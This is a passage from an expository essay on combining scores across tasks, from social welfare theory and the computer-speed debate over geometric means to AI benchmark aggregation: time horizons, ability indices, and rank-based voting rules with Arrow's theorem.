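2. By continuity, that plan is worse than one that costs only Ines something, if her loss is small enough. Say that −0.1 is small enough.
3. By the same reasoning, a plan worth −0.1 to Ines and 0 to Tom is worse than one that costs only Tom a sufficiently small amount, say 0.01.
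4. But if we divide Tom's utilities by 100, step 2 implies that the plan that costs Tom 0.01 is worse than the plan that costs Ines 0.1. This contradicts step 3.

So for at least one of them, say Ines, every plan that is good for her ranks above the neutral plan, however bad it is for Tom. Nebel then shows that Ines's utilities determine every other comparison too.

The theorem matters for well-being because well-being can be negative, as when a life is bad for the person who lives it. The theorem relies on the same invariance requirement that Morreau and Weymark dispute. Accuracies are never negative, so benchmarks that use only accuracy avoid the dictatorship result, but they still have the problem with zeros.

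### The dispute over computer speed

Computer engineers have argued about the geometric mean since the 1980s. They compare machines by how long each takes to run a set of programs, and often divide each time by that of a reference machine. Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued in 1986 that such normalised times call for a geometric mean. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, answered them with one of their own examples. Two of its machines, X and Y, are enough to show the difficulty:

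| | X's time | Y's time | Y's time ÷ X's | X's time ÷ Y's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Program 2 | 40 | 80 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 30 | 45 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Geometric mean | 28.3 | 28.3 | 1 | 1 |

Y takes 25 per cent longer on average if X is the reference machine, and X takes 25 per cent longer if Y is the reference. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both cases.

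The mathematician Fred Roberts analysed averages of this kind by asking which comparisons are meaningful in Suppes and Zinnes's sense. If each program's times have their own unit, a comparison of geometric means stays true when we change the units, but a comparison of arithmetic means may not. If all the times share a unit, both comparisons are meaningful. The raw times in the table share a unit, and dividing them by a reference machine's times removes it.

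Smith thought that the time needed to do a given amount of computing is the ultimate measure of a computer's performance. X finishes both programs in 60 units of time and Y in 90, so the tie is misleading. The original example has a third machine and gives the programs weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Y is the slowest of the three by weighted average time but the fastest by weighted geometric mean. Smith also described two computers that have equal geometric means, although one takes 1,001 seconds to run a pair of programs and the other takes 110. Smith conceded that the geometric mean gives consistent results whichever machine is the reference, but called it "consistently wrong". The remedy is to add up the times before comparing the totals with a reference machine. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, also objects that geometric means "do not predict execution time".

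Each reference machine corresponds to a different workload, so changing the reference is less arbitrary than it looks. Averaging the ratios to Y's times is correct if the two programs take equal total time on Y, which means running program 1 eight times for every run of program 2. X takes 200 units of time for that work and Y takes 160. Averaging the ratios to X's times is correct if program 1 runs only twice for every run of program 2, and then X takes 80 units and Y takes 100. The machines tie when program 1 runs four times as often as program 2. People who know their workload can therefore add up the times and don't need a geometric mean.

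Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, defends the geometric mean for people who do not know their workload. Two programs in SPEC, a widely used set of test programs, took 503 and 113 seconds on one machine. If we add the times, a ten per cent saving on the longer program counts 4.5 times as much as the same saving on the shorter one, though nobody thinks the longer program is 4.5 times as important. Nematallah concludes that equal percentage changes should count equally, and that we must therefore use the geometric mean.

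This is a good argument against adding the raw times. It does not show that equal percentages matter equally, because not knowing the right weights is not evidence that they are equal. For example, a bank that runs one program all day should still judge machines by that program.

Lieven Eeckhout proposed in 2024 to replace the geometric mean of speed-ups with the harmonic mean. Nematallah objects that this assumes the programs run back to back. The harmonic mean of speed-ups is the reciprocal of the average normalised time, so it equals the overall speed-up if every program originally took equally long. The harmonic mean also depends on the reference machine, since X and Y each have a harmonic mean speed-up of 0.8 over the other. Eeckhout's proposal therefore suits people replacing a particular machine on which they divide their time evenly among the programs.

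### Speed-ups in AI benchmarks

The choice of mean can decide which AI model leads a benchmark. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 32 working programs, most of them from scientific computing. The agents had eight hours to make each program faster without changing what it computes. The main score is the average share of running time that an agent saves. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first on this score with 67.4 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 59.4 per cent. But Opus 5.5 came first by geometric mean speed-up, with 3.94 against 3.83 for Sonnet 5.5.

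The two measures can disagree because they weight large speed-ups differently. Going from twice to four times as fast raises the time saved from 50 to 75 per cent of the original, while going from ten to twenty times as fast raises it only from 90 to 95 per cent. The geometric mean counts both as a doubling. Kimi K3 came seventh by time saved and third by geometric mean, though Liu and colleagues warn that single runs do not reliably rank agents only a few points apart.

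The reference here is the program the user already has, so it is not arbitrary. If the 32 programs originally took equally long, Sonnet 5.5's versions would finish the set about 3.1 times as fast as the originals, and Opus 5.5's about 2.5 times as fast. Someone with that workload should prefer Sonnet 5.5, even though Opus 5.5 has the higher geometric mean.

### Right answers and wrong answers

Most AI benchmarks measure accuracy, which we can report as the share of right answers or the share of wrong ones. The plain mean gives the same order either way, because the average error rate is 100 minus the average accuracy. The geometric mean does not:

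| Model | Geometric mean of accuracies (higher is better) | Geometric mean of error rates (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35.1 | 36.0 |
| B | 36.7 | 42.8 |
| C | 41.2 | 51.3 |

From best to worst, the geometric mean of accuracies gives the order C, B, A, and the geometric mean of error rates gives A, B, C. On Proofs, C gets two and a half times as many questions right as A, but A gets only 1.2 times as many wrong as C. On Exam, C gets three times as many wrong as A, but A gets only about 1.3 times as many right as C. Multiplying accuracies therefore gives the hardest tests great influence, while multiplying error rates gives the easiest tests great influence.

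Accuracy and error rate both have a true zero, since a model can get no questions right or no questions wrong. The invariance argument requires a true zero but gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

A user's purpose can determine whether to multiply the accuracies or the error rates. C was best for Mara's projects that need a fact, a program and a proof, because the product of the accuracies is the chance of completing all three parts, assuming they succeed or fail independently. Under the same assumption, the product of the error rates is the chance that all three fail. If she can use any one of the three, A is best, with a 95.3 per cent chance of at least one success, against 92.2 for B and 86.5 for C.

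We could avoid choosing between counting right answers and counting wrong ones by multiplying odds, which are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A's odds are 9 on Exam, 0.92 on Coding and 0.11 on Proofs, with a product of 0.92. The products for B and C are 0.63 and 0.52. Counting wrong answers instead turns each product into its reciprocal and makes the lowest one best, so A stays first. But halving the Exam scores does not multiply every model's odds by the same factor, so this method loses the protection against changes of unit that made the geometric mean attractive.

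### One zero cancels every other score

Suppose model F scores 95 on Exam, 70 on Coding and 0 on Proofs, while model G scores 10 on all three. G ranks higher because its geometric mean is 10 and F's is 0. F's mean would stay at 0 even with perfect scores on Exam and Coding. This ranking is right if every project needs a proof, but absurd for someone who mostly needs code.

Designers can replace zeros with a small positive number, but the ranking may then depend on which number they choose. If we raise F's zero to 1, its geometric mean is 18.8 and it beats G, but if we raise it to 0.1, its geometric mean is 8.7 and it loses. The harmonic mean has a similar problem. SWE-fficiency, which compares an agent's speed-ups with those of human experts, raises any ratio below 0.001 to that value. When *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* raised the minimum to 0.5,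 six of eight submissions changed rank.

Speed-up benchmarks have a more natural solution. Accelerate Bench counts a failed attempt as a speed-up of 1, and *AscendGYM* (2026), a test of AI-written code for specialised chips, keeps the original program when an agent finds no improvement. Both treatments make sense for users who check an agent's work, because they can discard a bad attempt and keep using the original program, whereas a wrong proof leaves them with nothing to fall back on.

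On GLUE and SuperGLUE, *Vote'n'Rank* found the same seven systems in the top seven places with either the arithmetic or the geometric mean. Over the whole leaderboards, though, the rank correlations were only 0.56 and 0.45, so the two means ordered roughly a quarter of all pairs differently.

### When a benchmark has a ratio scale

Running time, memory and energy are measured on ratio scales, but correlations between a system's answers and the correct ones are unsuitable for the geometric mean because they can be negative.

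Accuracy has a true zero as a count of right answers, but zero accuracy need not correspond to zero ability. If Exam had only two options per question, correcting for guessing would turn scores of 90, 80 and 70 into 80, 60 and 40. The geometric means would then be 33.7 for A, 33.3 for B and 34.2 for C, so A would overtake B. A score of 0 on Proofs also would not show that a model has no mathematical ability, because it might still solve easier problems.

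The geometric mean is most useful for quantities that have true zeros but no common unit, such as running time and energy use. It lets us compare programs without deciding how many joules a second is worth, but only if we accept that using a tenth less energy is as valuable as taking a tenth less time. A user with cheap electricity and an urgent deadline would value the time more.

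## Common units: money, time and estimated ability

A company that has to weigh seconds of waiting against joules of energy can price both in pounds and add the costs. Money is then the "outside thing" that Luce and Raiffa could not find for two people's utilities. Other writers have proposed noticeable differences, working time and estimated ability as the common unit.

### The smallest gain a person can notice

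Edgeworth assumed that the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure is equal for everyone, and called this "a first principle incapable of proof". If he was right, we can compare people's gains in pleasure by counting noticeable steps. Suppose Ines could notice 20 steps of improvement from the pool to the library, and Tom could notice 15 in the opposite direction. The library would win by five steps.

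Such steps exist because people cannot detect very small differences. Ng describes someone who likes exactly two spoons of sugar in coffee. This person may be unable to taste the difference between 2 spoons and 1.95, or between 1.95 and 1.9, yet prefer 2 to 1.9. Each small change affects the person's utility, but only the two together produce a preference.

Ng derives Edgeworth's assumption from a principle about majorities. In a population with an even number of people, one option is better than another if at least half of them prefer it and nobody prefers the other. The others may be slightly worse off, as long as they do not notice. If social welfare never jumps when utilities change very slightly, it must stay the same when half the people gain just under a noticeable step and the other half lose just as much.

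We can follow the rest of the argument with Ines, Tom and two neighbours, Una and Vic:

1. Ines and Una each gain one step, and Vic and Tom each lose one. Social welfare stays the same.
2. Ines and Vic each gain one step, and Una and Tom each lose one. Social welfare again stays the same.
3. Una and Vic are now back where they started. Ines has gained two steps and Tom has lost two.

A step for Ines therefore counts as much as a step for Tom. The same reasoning applies to any two people, so social welfare is the unweighted sum of everyone's steps.

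The principle is attractive because a loss that nobody notices seems harmless. But Tom suffers two such losses in the argument, and he may well notice them together, as the coffee drinker does. Someone who accepted the principle only because unnoticed losses seem harmless could reasonably reject its second use.

The principle also assumes much of what Ng wants to prove. It applies to any half of the population, so it rules out that Ines's half feels each step more strongly than Tom's. Jevons's imaginary mind, which feels everything a thousand times as strongly as another, could notice the same number of steps. Experimenters might count the steps, but the claim that each one matters equally is an ethical judgement. The principle also favours people who make fine distinctions. A trained taster may notice many more steps between bad and good coffee than Tom does, without caring more about coffee.

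### A unit that several utilities share

Caradonna and Raines look for a common unit in people's preferences instead of their sensations. The simplest such unit is money. If the amount Ines and Tom would each pay for a plan does not depend on how much money they have, we can write each person's utility as the plan's value to them in pounds plus the pounds they hold. Another pound then adds 1 to either utility. If Ines would pay £500 to have the library instead of the pool, and Tom would need £300 to accept the library, the sum of their utilities is 200 higher with the library.

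The general definition replaces the pound with any operation that we can apply to a state of affairs in larger or smaller amounts. Write φₜ(x) for the state x after we add t units. The operation has to meet two conditions:

φ₀(x) = x and φₛ(φₜ(x)) = φₛ₊ₜ(x).

Adding nothing changes nothing, and adding t units and then s units is the same as adding s + t at once. The operation is a unit for a utility function u if

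u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

whenever we can carry it out. Caradonna and Raines call several people's utilities comparable when a single operation is a unit for all of them. Nobody has to be able to buy the thing that the operation adds. It could, for example, increase everything that everybody consumes by the same percentage.

Their main existence result concerns one person at a time. Suppose an operation always makes a person better off, and adding the same amount of it to two options never reverses the person's preference between them. Then it is a unit for some utility function that represents the person's preferences. Every smooth utility function also has such a unit. Choosing the unit fixes the utilities except for an added constant, so halving Ines's utilities means measuring them in a unit that is twice as large for her.

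Several people share a unit only if, from every state, some small change would raise all their utilities at the same rate. Caradonna and Raines prove that this is also sufficient under a mild technical condition. If no change would benefit all of them, no choice of numbers makes their utilities comparable. Preferences can therefore refute a claim of comparability, although Robbins thought nobody could test such claims.

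They advise a planner to add up comparable utilities. No other way of ranking uses only gains and losses measured in the common unit and meets independence, the strong Pareto principle and anonymity. The proof closely follows that of d'Aspremont and Gevers, but they assumed that the units were comparable, while here that follows from the definition.

### Equal amounts for rich and poor

The definition gives no reason to count equal amounts of the unit equally for everyone. Suppose Ines earns £100,000 a year, Tom earns £20,000, and each cares only about their own income. A proposal would take £1,000 from Ines and give Tom £500, with the other £500 lost in administration.

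| Common unit | Change for Ines | Change for Tom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 for each of them | −1,000 | +500 | −500 |
| About 1 per cent more income for each of them | −1.0 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| £5 for Ines together with £1 for Tom | −200 | +500 | +300 |

All three units meet the definition. The proposal is bad when measured in the first unit and good when measured in the other two, and nothing in either person's preferences determines which unit to use. Because Ines and Tom care about different things, any two smooth utility functions that represent their preferences share some unit, so we could justify any weights by choosing a suitable unit.

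The definition excludes more when many people have preferences about the same few things. For sufficiently varied preferences about lotteries, Caradonna and Raines show that the common units lead only to weighted sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the Nash product, and mixtures of the two. The range rule is one of the weighted sums, and its unit is a small shift of probability from the worst prize to the best. The unit for the Nash product scales the chances of every prize except the worst up or down by the same proportion, and the chance of the worst prize changes to make up the difference. These rules can rank options differently, so the choice of unit still matters. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that comparable utilities measure how much anyone feels.

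Their example of a tax reform has three households that spend 20, 50 and 80 per cent of their incomes on the first of two goods, and the third household is twice as rich as each of the others. The government can tax either good, raising the same revenue either way. One way to compare the taxes is to calculate how much money each household would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is before and after each tax, and add up the changes. The total loss is 1.55 if the first good is taxed and 1.31 if the second is, so this method favours taxing the second. But those money figures aren't consistent with any common unit. If we use an equal percentage increase in consumption as the unit, the losses are 0.65 and 0.88, which favours taxing the first good.

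This is a good reason to distrust sums of money at reference prices, but a weaker reason to tax the first good. At current prices, both taxes cost the households the same total amount. The first tax looks better in the percentage unit because the rich household pays most of it, and a pound from that household counts half as much as a pound from the others. Many people would accept this weighting, but they would do so because of a view about rich and poor.

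### Exchange rates between metrics

Benchmark designers have also borrowed the idea of an exchange rate. In 2021, Zhiyi Ma, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Dynascore, which ranks language models by accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness together. It uses the marginal rate of substitution from economics, which is the amount of one good that a consumer would give up for a little more of another without becoming worse off.

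Dynascore estimates these rates from the models on the leaderboard. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 80 per cent and uses 4 gigabytes of memory, and the next has an accuracy of 85 per cent and uses 14. The second is five points more accurate and uses ten more gigabytes, so two gigabytes count as much as one point. A third model that has an accuracy of 83 per cent and uses 6 gigabytes then beats the first by two points, because it is three points more accurate and its two extra gigabytes count as one point. It also beats the second by two points.

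The conversion gives unlike metrics a common unit, but its rate reflects the trade-offs in the models developers have built, not the trade-offs users would accept. A person whose phone has 5 gigabytes of memory cannot use the third model at all, while someone with a large server may not care about memory. Adding a new model to the leaderboard can also change the rate and so reverse the order of two others, as it can under the range rule.

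### Working time and pay

Human work provides a unit from outside the leaderboard. Suppose a person needs 3 minutes for an Exam question, an hour for a Coding problem and two hours for a proof. Suppose also that the going rate is £20 an hour for the Exam questions, £60 for programming and £15 for proofs, which students write. A correct answer is then worth £1 on Exam, £60 on Coding and £30 on Proofs. If each model attempts one problem of each kind, we can calculate the expected amount of human work it replaces:

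| Measure | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working time replaced, in minutes | 43.5 | 49.2 | 56.1 | C, B, A |
| Pay replaced, in pounds | 32.7 | 37.7 | 32.2 | B, A, C |

Both rows are weighted sums of accuracies, like Mara's expected result, except that the weights are the time needed or the pay for each kind of problem rather than her own judgement of what a success is worth. These weights are reasonable for a company that would otherwise hire people to do the work. But if the students' pay rose to £60 an hour, C would overtake the other two even though no model had improved.

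Pay also depends on how much the buyer can afford. An advertising agency may pay more for a drawing than a school can, even if the drawing matters more to the school. A benchmark that adds up pounds therefore gives more weight to what rich customers want, just as adding up willingness to pay favours the rich in the town's choice between plans.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients have paid for. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

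A success rate of this kind weights every project equally, whatever its price. An agent that completes ten logos at £50 each has more successes than one that completes a single £5,000 animation, but the work it has replaced is worth only a tenth as much. Readers who want to know the economic value of the work would also need the prices.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses working time differently. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a human, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, instead of adding up scores. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate equals some fixed value, usually 50 per cent.

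We can estimate horizons for the running example by drawing straight lines between each model's three scores on a logarithmic time scale. At a success rate of 50 per cent, the horizons are 52 minutes for A, 66 for B and 22 for C. At 20 per cent, they are 100 minutes for A, 104 for B and more than two hours for C. B is therefore best for someone who needs an even chance of success, and C for someone who can try many times and check the results.

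The horizon is easier to understand than an average of percentages that measure different things, but it assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. A long multiplication may take a person half an hour but a computer almost no time. Two kinds of work that take people equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and a single horizon would then depend on how many tasks of each kind the test contained.

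### Estimating ability and difficulty together

It is also possible to estimate a common scale from the scores themselves. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted a method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who have taken different exams. They assume that every model has one ability and every benchmark has one difficulty, both on the same scale. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

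σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as ability increases.

Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. It can also track progress for longer than any single benchmark can, since old benchmarks become too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones.

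The scores do not determine the zero or the unit of the ability scale. If we add 10 to every ability and every difficulty, the differences stay the same, and so do the predictions. The predictions also stay the same if we double all the abilities and difficulties and halve the slopes. To fix both the zero and the unit, Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

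The research group Epoch AI, which did much of this work, uses the same equation for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. The index has no maximum, and Epoch AI may revisit these two reference points as it adds models and benchmarks.

Two benchmarks of equal difficulty show what the slopes do. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21:

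| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a model's score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 index points on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A gap of ten percentage points on WeirdML is therefore evidence of a larger difference in ability than the same gap on ARC-AGI.

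Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that a gain from 100 to 110 should "in theory" be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the shape of the curve that the group chose. Suppose we replace each ability C with X = e^C and each difficulty D with Y = e^D. The expected score becomes

X^α / (X^α + Y^α),

which gives exactly the same predictions. But equal differences on the old scale are now equal ratios on the new one. Arrow made the same point about squaring von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The order of the models stays the same, so this matters little to someone choosing a model, but it matters to anyone who claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

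Ho and colleagues tried to make their ability estimates easier to interpret by relating them to METR's time horizons. On models set aside for testing, estimated ability explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62 per cent. Their formula gives a horizon of about four minutes for the original GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5.

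Each extra point of ability multiplies the horizon instead of adding to it. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly doubling the horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to a horizon about 16 times as long. The rate may differ for later models.

### Slopes as exchange rates

A simplified version of the model shows how the slopes affect a ranking. The equation implies that the logarithm of a model's odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) is α_b(C_m − D_b). The log-odds in the running example are:

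| Model | Exam | Coding | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | −0.08 | −2.20 |
| B | 1.39 | 0.24 | −2.09 |
| C | 0.85 | −0.41 | −1.10 |

Suppose we know the slopes and difficulties and choose each model's ability to make the squared errors in these log-odds as small as possible. The solution is

C_m = Σ α_b(L_mb + α_b·D_b) / Σ α_b²,

where L_mb is the model's log-odds on task b, and the sums run over the tasks. The difficulties add the same amount to every model's ability, and the denominator is also the same for all of them. We can therefore rank the models by the sum of α_b·L_mb, which is a weighted sum of log-odds with the slopes as weights.

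| Slopes of Exam, Coding and Proofs | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.08 | −0.46 | −0.66 | A, B, C |
| 1, 2, 2 | −2.36 | −2.31 | −2.16 | C, B, A |

With equal slopes, A ranks first because it is strong on Exam. If Coding and Proofs have twice the slope of Exam, the order reverses. The slopes therefore act as exchange rates between tasks, although nobody has to choose them by hand.

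The data determine the weights. In this simplified model, a task gets a steep slope if its log-odds of success rise quickly with the ability that the tasks measure together, and a shallow one if they barely change with it. The weights therefore reflect how well a task reveals the common ability, not how useful the task is. A tax law benchmark whose results were barely related to those of other benchmarks would get little weight, even if a firm of tax lawyers cared about it a great deal. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their own field.

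Three models are too few to estimate the slopes sensibly. If we fitted the slopes to the running table without constraints, Proofs would get a slope of the opposite sign from Exam and Coding, because C is the best model on Proofs and the worst on the other two. A higher Proofs score would then count as evidence of lower ability. Epoch AI avoids this by allowing only positive slopes. Its full model also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and scores near 0 or 100 per cent give little information about differences in ability, so the real weights are more complicated than in this example.

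Because the index fits all its data together, adding models or benchmarks can slightly change the values of old models whose own scores have not changed. Like the range rule, it therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, although one new model has much less influence among hundreds than among three.

Duplicate benchmarks also remain a problem. *Balance of Benchmarks* tested a similar method on developers' published scores for 148 benchmarks. Under equal weighting, listing some benchmarks several times with the same scores moved models by 1.95 places on average. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63 places. The study also found that using the full collection instead of ten selected benchmarks improved predictions of how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the fit.

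### How many abilities do benchmarks measure?

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can cleanly capture what a model can do, but they use one for simplicity. Their prediction errors show what it misses. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

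Principal component analysis gives a rough measure of how well one number can summarize a model's benchmark scores. The first component is the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation among models. If it explained all the variation, a single ability would be enough to reproduce every score.

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks. They ran each model with two harnesses, the programs that let a model use tools and carry out actions. The first component explained 67.1 per cent of the variation across benchmarks. The second explained another 10.1 per cent and separated one harness from the others. When all the models used the same harness, the first component's share rose to 73.7 per cent.

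Across 5,896 individual problems from those benchmarks, however, the first component explained only 32.0 per cent of the variance. Averaging many problems into one score hides much of the variation specific to each problem. Some of that variation is luck, since an agent may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, but some may be real differences in skill. The one-number summary therefore predicts a benchmark score much better than it predicts whether a model will solve a given problem.

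Shi and colleagues also found that benchmarks differ in how much information they add. After they selected 12 of the 54, each of the others had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with at least one of those 12. FinanceAgent, a test of financial analysis, was among the hardest to predict from other benchmarks. Someone choosing a model for a bank would lose valuable information by relying on the common component.

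The share can be much higher in a single field. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, and the first component explained 95.25 per cent of the variation. Yet within two pairs of tasks with similar content, the rankings of the models were very different. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.29 for one pair and 0.24 for the other. In each case, the two tasks put more than a third of the pairs of models in opposite orders.

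High shares and unstable rankings can occur together because the models in a study often range from very weak to very strong. Weak models do badly on almost everything, which creates a large first component, but models with similar abilities can still change order from task to task. Berriche and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement they found to scoring rules, such as whether a partly correct answer earns partial credit. Scores that share a common component can also still contain measurement errors. One benchmark's software cut off Qwen3.6's answers at the first line break, and correcting this raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points.

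Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared different assumptions about ability, using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard. One assumption was that each model has a single general ability. Another was that it also has a separate ability for each benchmark, and this predicted answers the researchers had held back more accurately. It scored 0.95, against 0.90 for the single ability, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

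The general ability was strong and increased with model size, but some of the separate abilities moved in opposite directions. After accounting for general ability, models set up for conversation-style instructions did better on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but worse on MuSR, a reasoning test. A single score would combine these effects and hide the trade-off.

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by general ability alone, after adjusting for factors such as who had submitted them. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original. Of the models in the original top 1 per cent, about nine in ten stayed in the top 10 per cent, but only one stayed in the top 1 per cent. Estimates of general ability may be enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to identify the best.

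### Correlated gains and valuable gains

Even a perfect correlation between two tasks would not show that gains on them are equally valuable. Suppose Ines and Tom work for the same company, so their incomes always rise and fall together. We could predict either income from the other, but we would not know whether a pound matters more to Ines or to Tom.

Similarly, suppose that every model that gains ten points on Exam also gains one point on Proofs. We could infer from the slopes that one point on Proofs is as much evidence of ability as ten on Exam, but not whether Mara would give up ten correct exam answers for one correct proof. She might value the proof a thousand times as much, or have no use for it.

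If the correlation were perfect, this would not affect her choice of model, because the same model would be best on both tasks, but it would affect how much she should pay for the better model. Real correlations are imperfect, so it can also affect her choice whenever she compares two models of similar ability, one better at exams and the other at proofs.

Correlations can also change when developers train models for particular tests. If a company trained a model intensively on exam questions, its Exam score could rise without any improvement in its proofs. The old slopes would convert part of that gain into a higher estimate of general ability.

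Mara can still use an ability estimate if she converts it back into expected scores on the kinds of work she needs. An increase from 145 to 150 on the Epoch index raises the expected score by about 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. If her requests resembled one of these benchmarks, she could calculate how many more the better model would probably get right. To combine different kinds of request, she would have to weight each kind by its number and its value to her, and the benchmark scores include neither.

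## Using rankings alone

An ordinal benchmark uses a task's scores only to put the models in order. The order is A, B, C on Exam; B, A, C on Coding; and C, B, A on Proofs. These orders stay the same if we mark Exam out of 50, add questions that every model answers correctly, or count wrong answers instead of right ones. *Vote'n'Rank* favours rankings for this reason. With rankings, a designer can combine accuracy with the amount of computing a model uses without first deciding how to convert one into the other.

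### Four ways to combine rankings

The usual rules start by counting the tasks on which each model beats each of the others:

| Model | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| B | 2 | – | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 33% |

A model's mean win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins, counted over all tasks. With n tasks and m models, each model has n(m − 1) comparisons, which is six here.

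The Borda count gives a model one point for each model it beats on each task, so the totals in the table are Borda counts. Dividing them all by six does not change their order, so the two rules always agree when there are no ties.

Pairwise majority ranks one model above another if the first wins on more tasks. B beats both A and C by two tasks to one, and A beats C by two to one, so the order is again B, A, C. A model that beats every other model in this way, as B does here, is called a Condorcet winner.

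Maximal lotteries give each model a probability instead of a rank. The margin of one model over another is the number of tasks it wins minus the number it loses. A lottery is maximal if a model drawn from it has an expected margin of at least zero against every model. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1, so here the lottery picks B.

All four rules put B first, whereas the mean score puts A first.

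### Places as a unit

The Borda count still compares tasks with each other, because it treats every step in rank as equal. If A finishes one place above B on Exam with a ten-point lead, and B finishes one place above A on Proofs with a one-point lead, the two results cancel.

Other scales of points are possible, and the rankings alone don't determine which is right. The Dowdall rule gives 1 point for first place, ½ for second and ⅓ for third, so the gap between the top two places is the largest. *Vote'n'Rank* compares this rule to the Eurovision Song Contest, where the best entries get 12, 10 and 8 points.

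Majority voting ignores how many places separate two models on a task, but it counts a win on any task equally, so duplicating a task still gives it more influence. If a designer adds a second copy of Exam, A and B each beat the other on two of the four tasks, so they tie. Lanctot and colleagues accept this, and point out that a rule that ignores copies, such as Nash averaging, leaves an evaluator no way to make an important task count more.

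How many points a place is worth depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose model E, with scores of 85, 0 and 0, joins the leaderboard together with a near-copy, H, with scores of 84, 0 and 0. Both are worse than A on every task. But they come between A and B on Exam, so A's lead there grows from one place to three, while B's leads on Coding and Proofs stay at one place each:

| | A | B | C | E | H |
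|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count with three models | 3 | 4 | 2 | – | – |
| Borda count with five models | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

With E alone, A and B would tie at 6 points. Each further near-copy adds a point to A's lead over B, so A's developer could take first place by submitting weak models. This would not work under majority voting, since B still beats A on two tasks out of three.

### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

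Zhang and Hardt apply Arrow's theorem to tasks and models. With at least three tasks and three models, no ordinal benchmark can meet all of Arrow's conditions. One of these conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires here that adding models not change the order of any two already on the leaderboard.

The mean win rate violates independence. Zhang and Hardt illustrate this with nine tasks and three models, which we can call P, Q and R, and then add a fourth model, S:

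| Number of tasks | Order without S | Order with S |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Without S, P and Q tie, with 10 wins each in 18 comparisons. With S, Q has 19 wins in 27 comparisons and P has 16, so Q moves ahead. Yet no task has changed its order of P, Q and R, and S is worse than Q on all nine tasks. (Zhang and Hardt also count each model's comparison with itself, which raises the number of comparisons to 36. They print P's win rate as 17/36, but it should be 16/36. The order is the same either way.)

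Majority voting satisfies independence but does not always produce a ranking. In this example, P beats Q by six tasks to three, Q beats R by seven to two, and R beats P by five to four.

The maximal lottery for this cycle gives P a probability of 5/9, Q 1/9 and R 3/9. We can check it against each model in turn. P has a margin of 3 over Q, Q has a margin of 5 over R, and R has a margin of 1 over P. Against P, the lottery's expected margin is therefore

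(1/9)·(−3) + (3/9)·(1) = 0,

and it is also 0 against Q and R. Against S it is 1, so S gets no probability and its arrival changes nothing. The theorem does not rule this out, because a lottery is not a ranking.

### How often added models change the order

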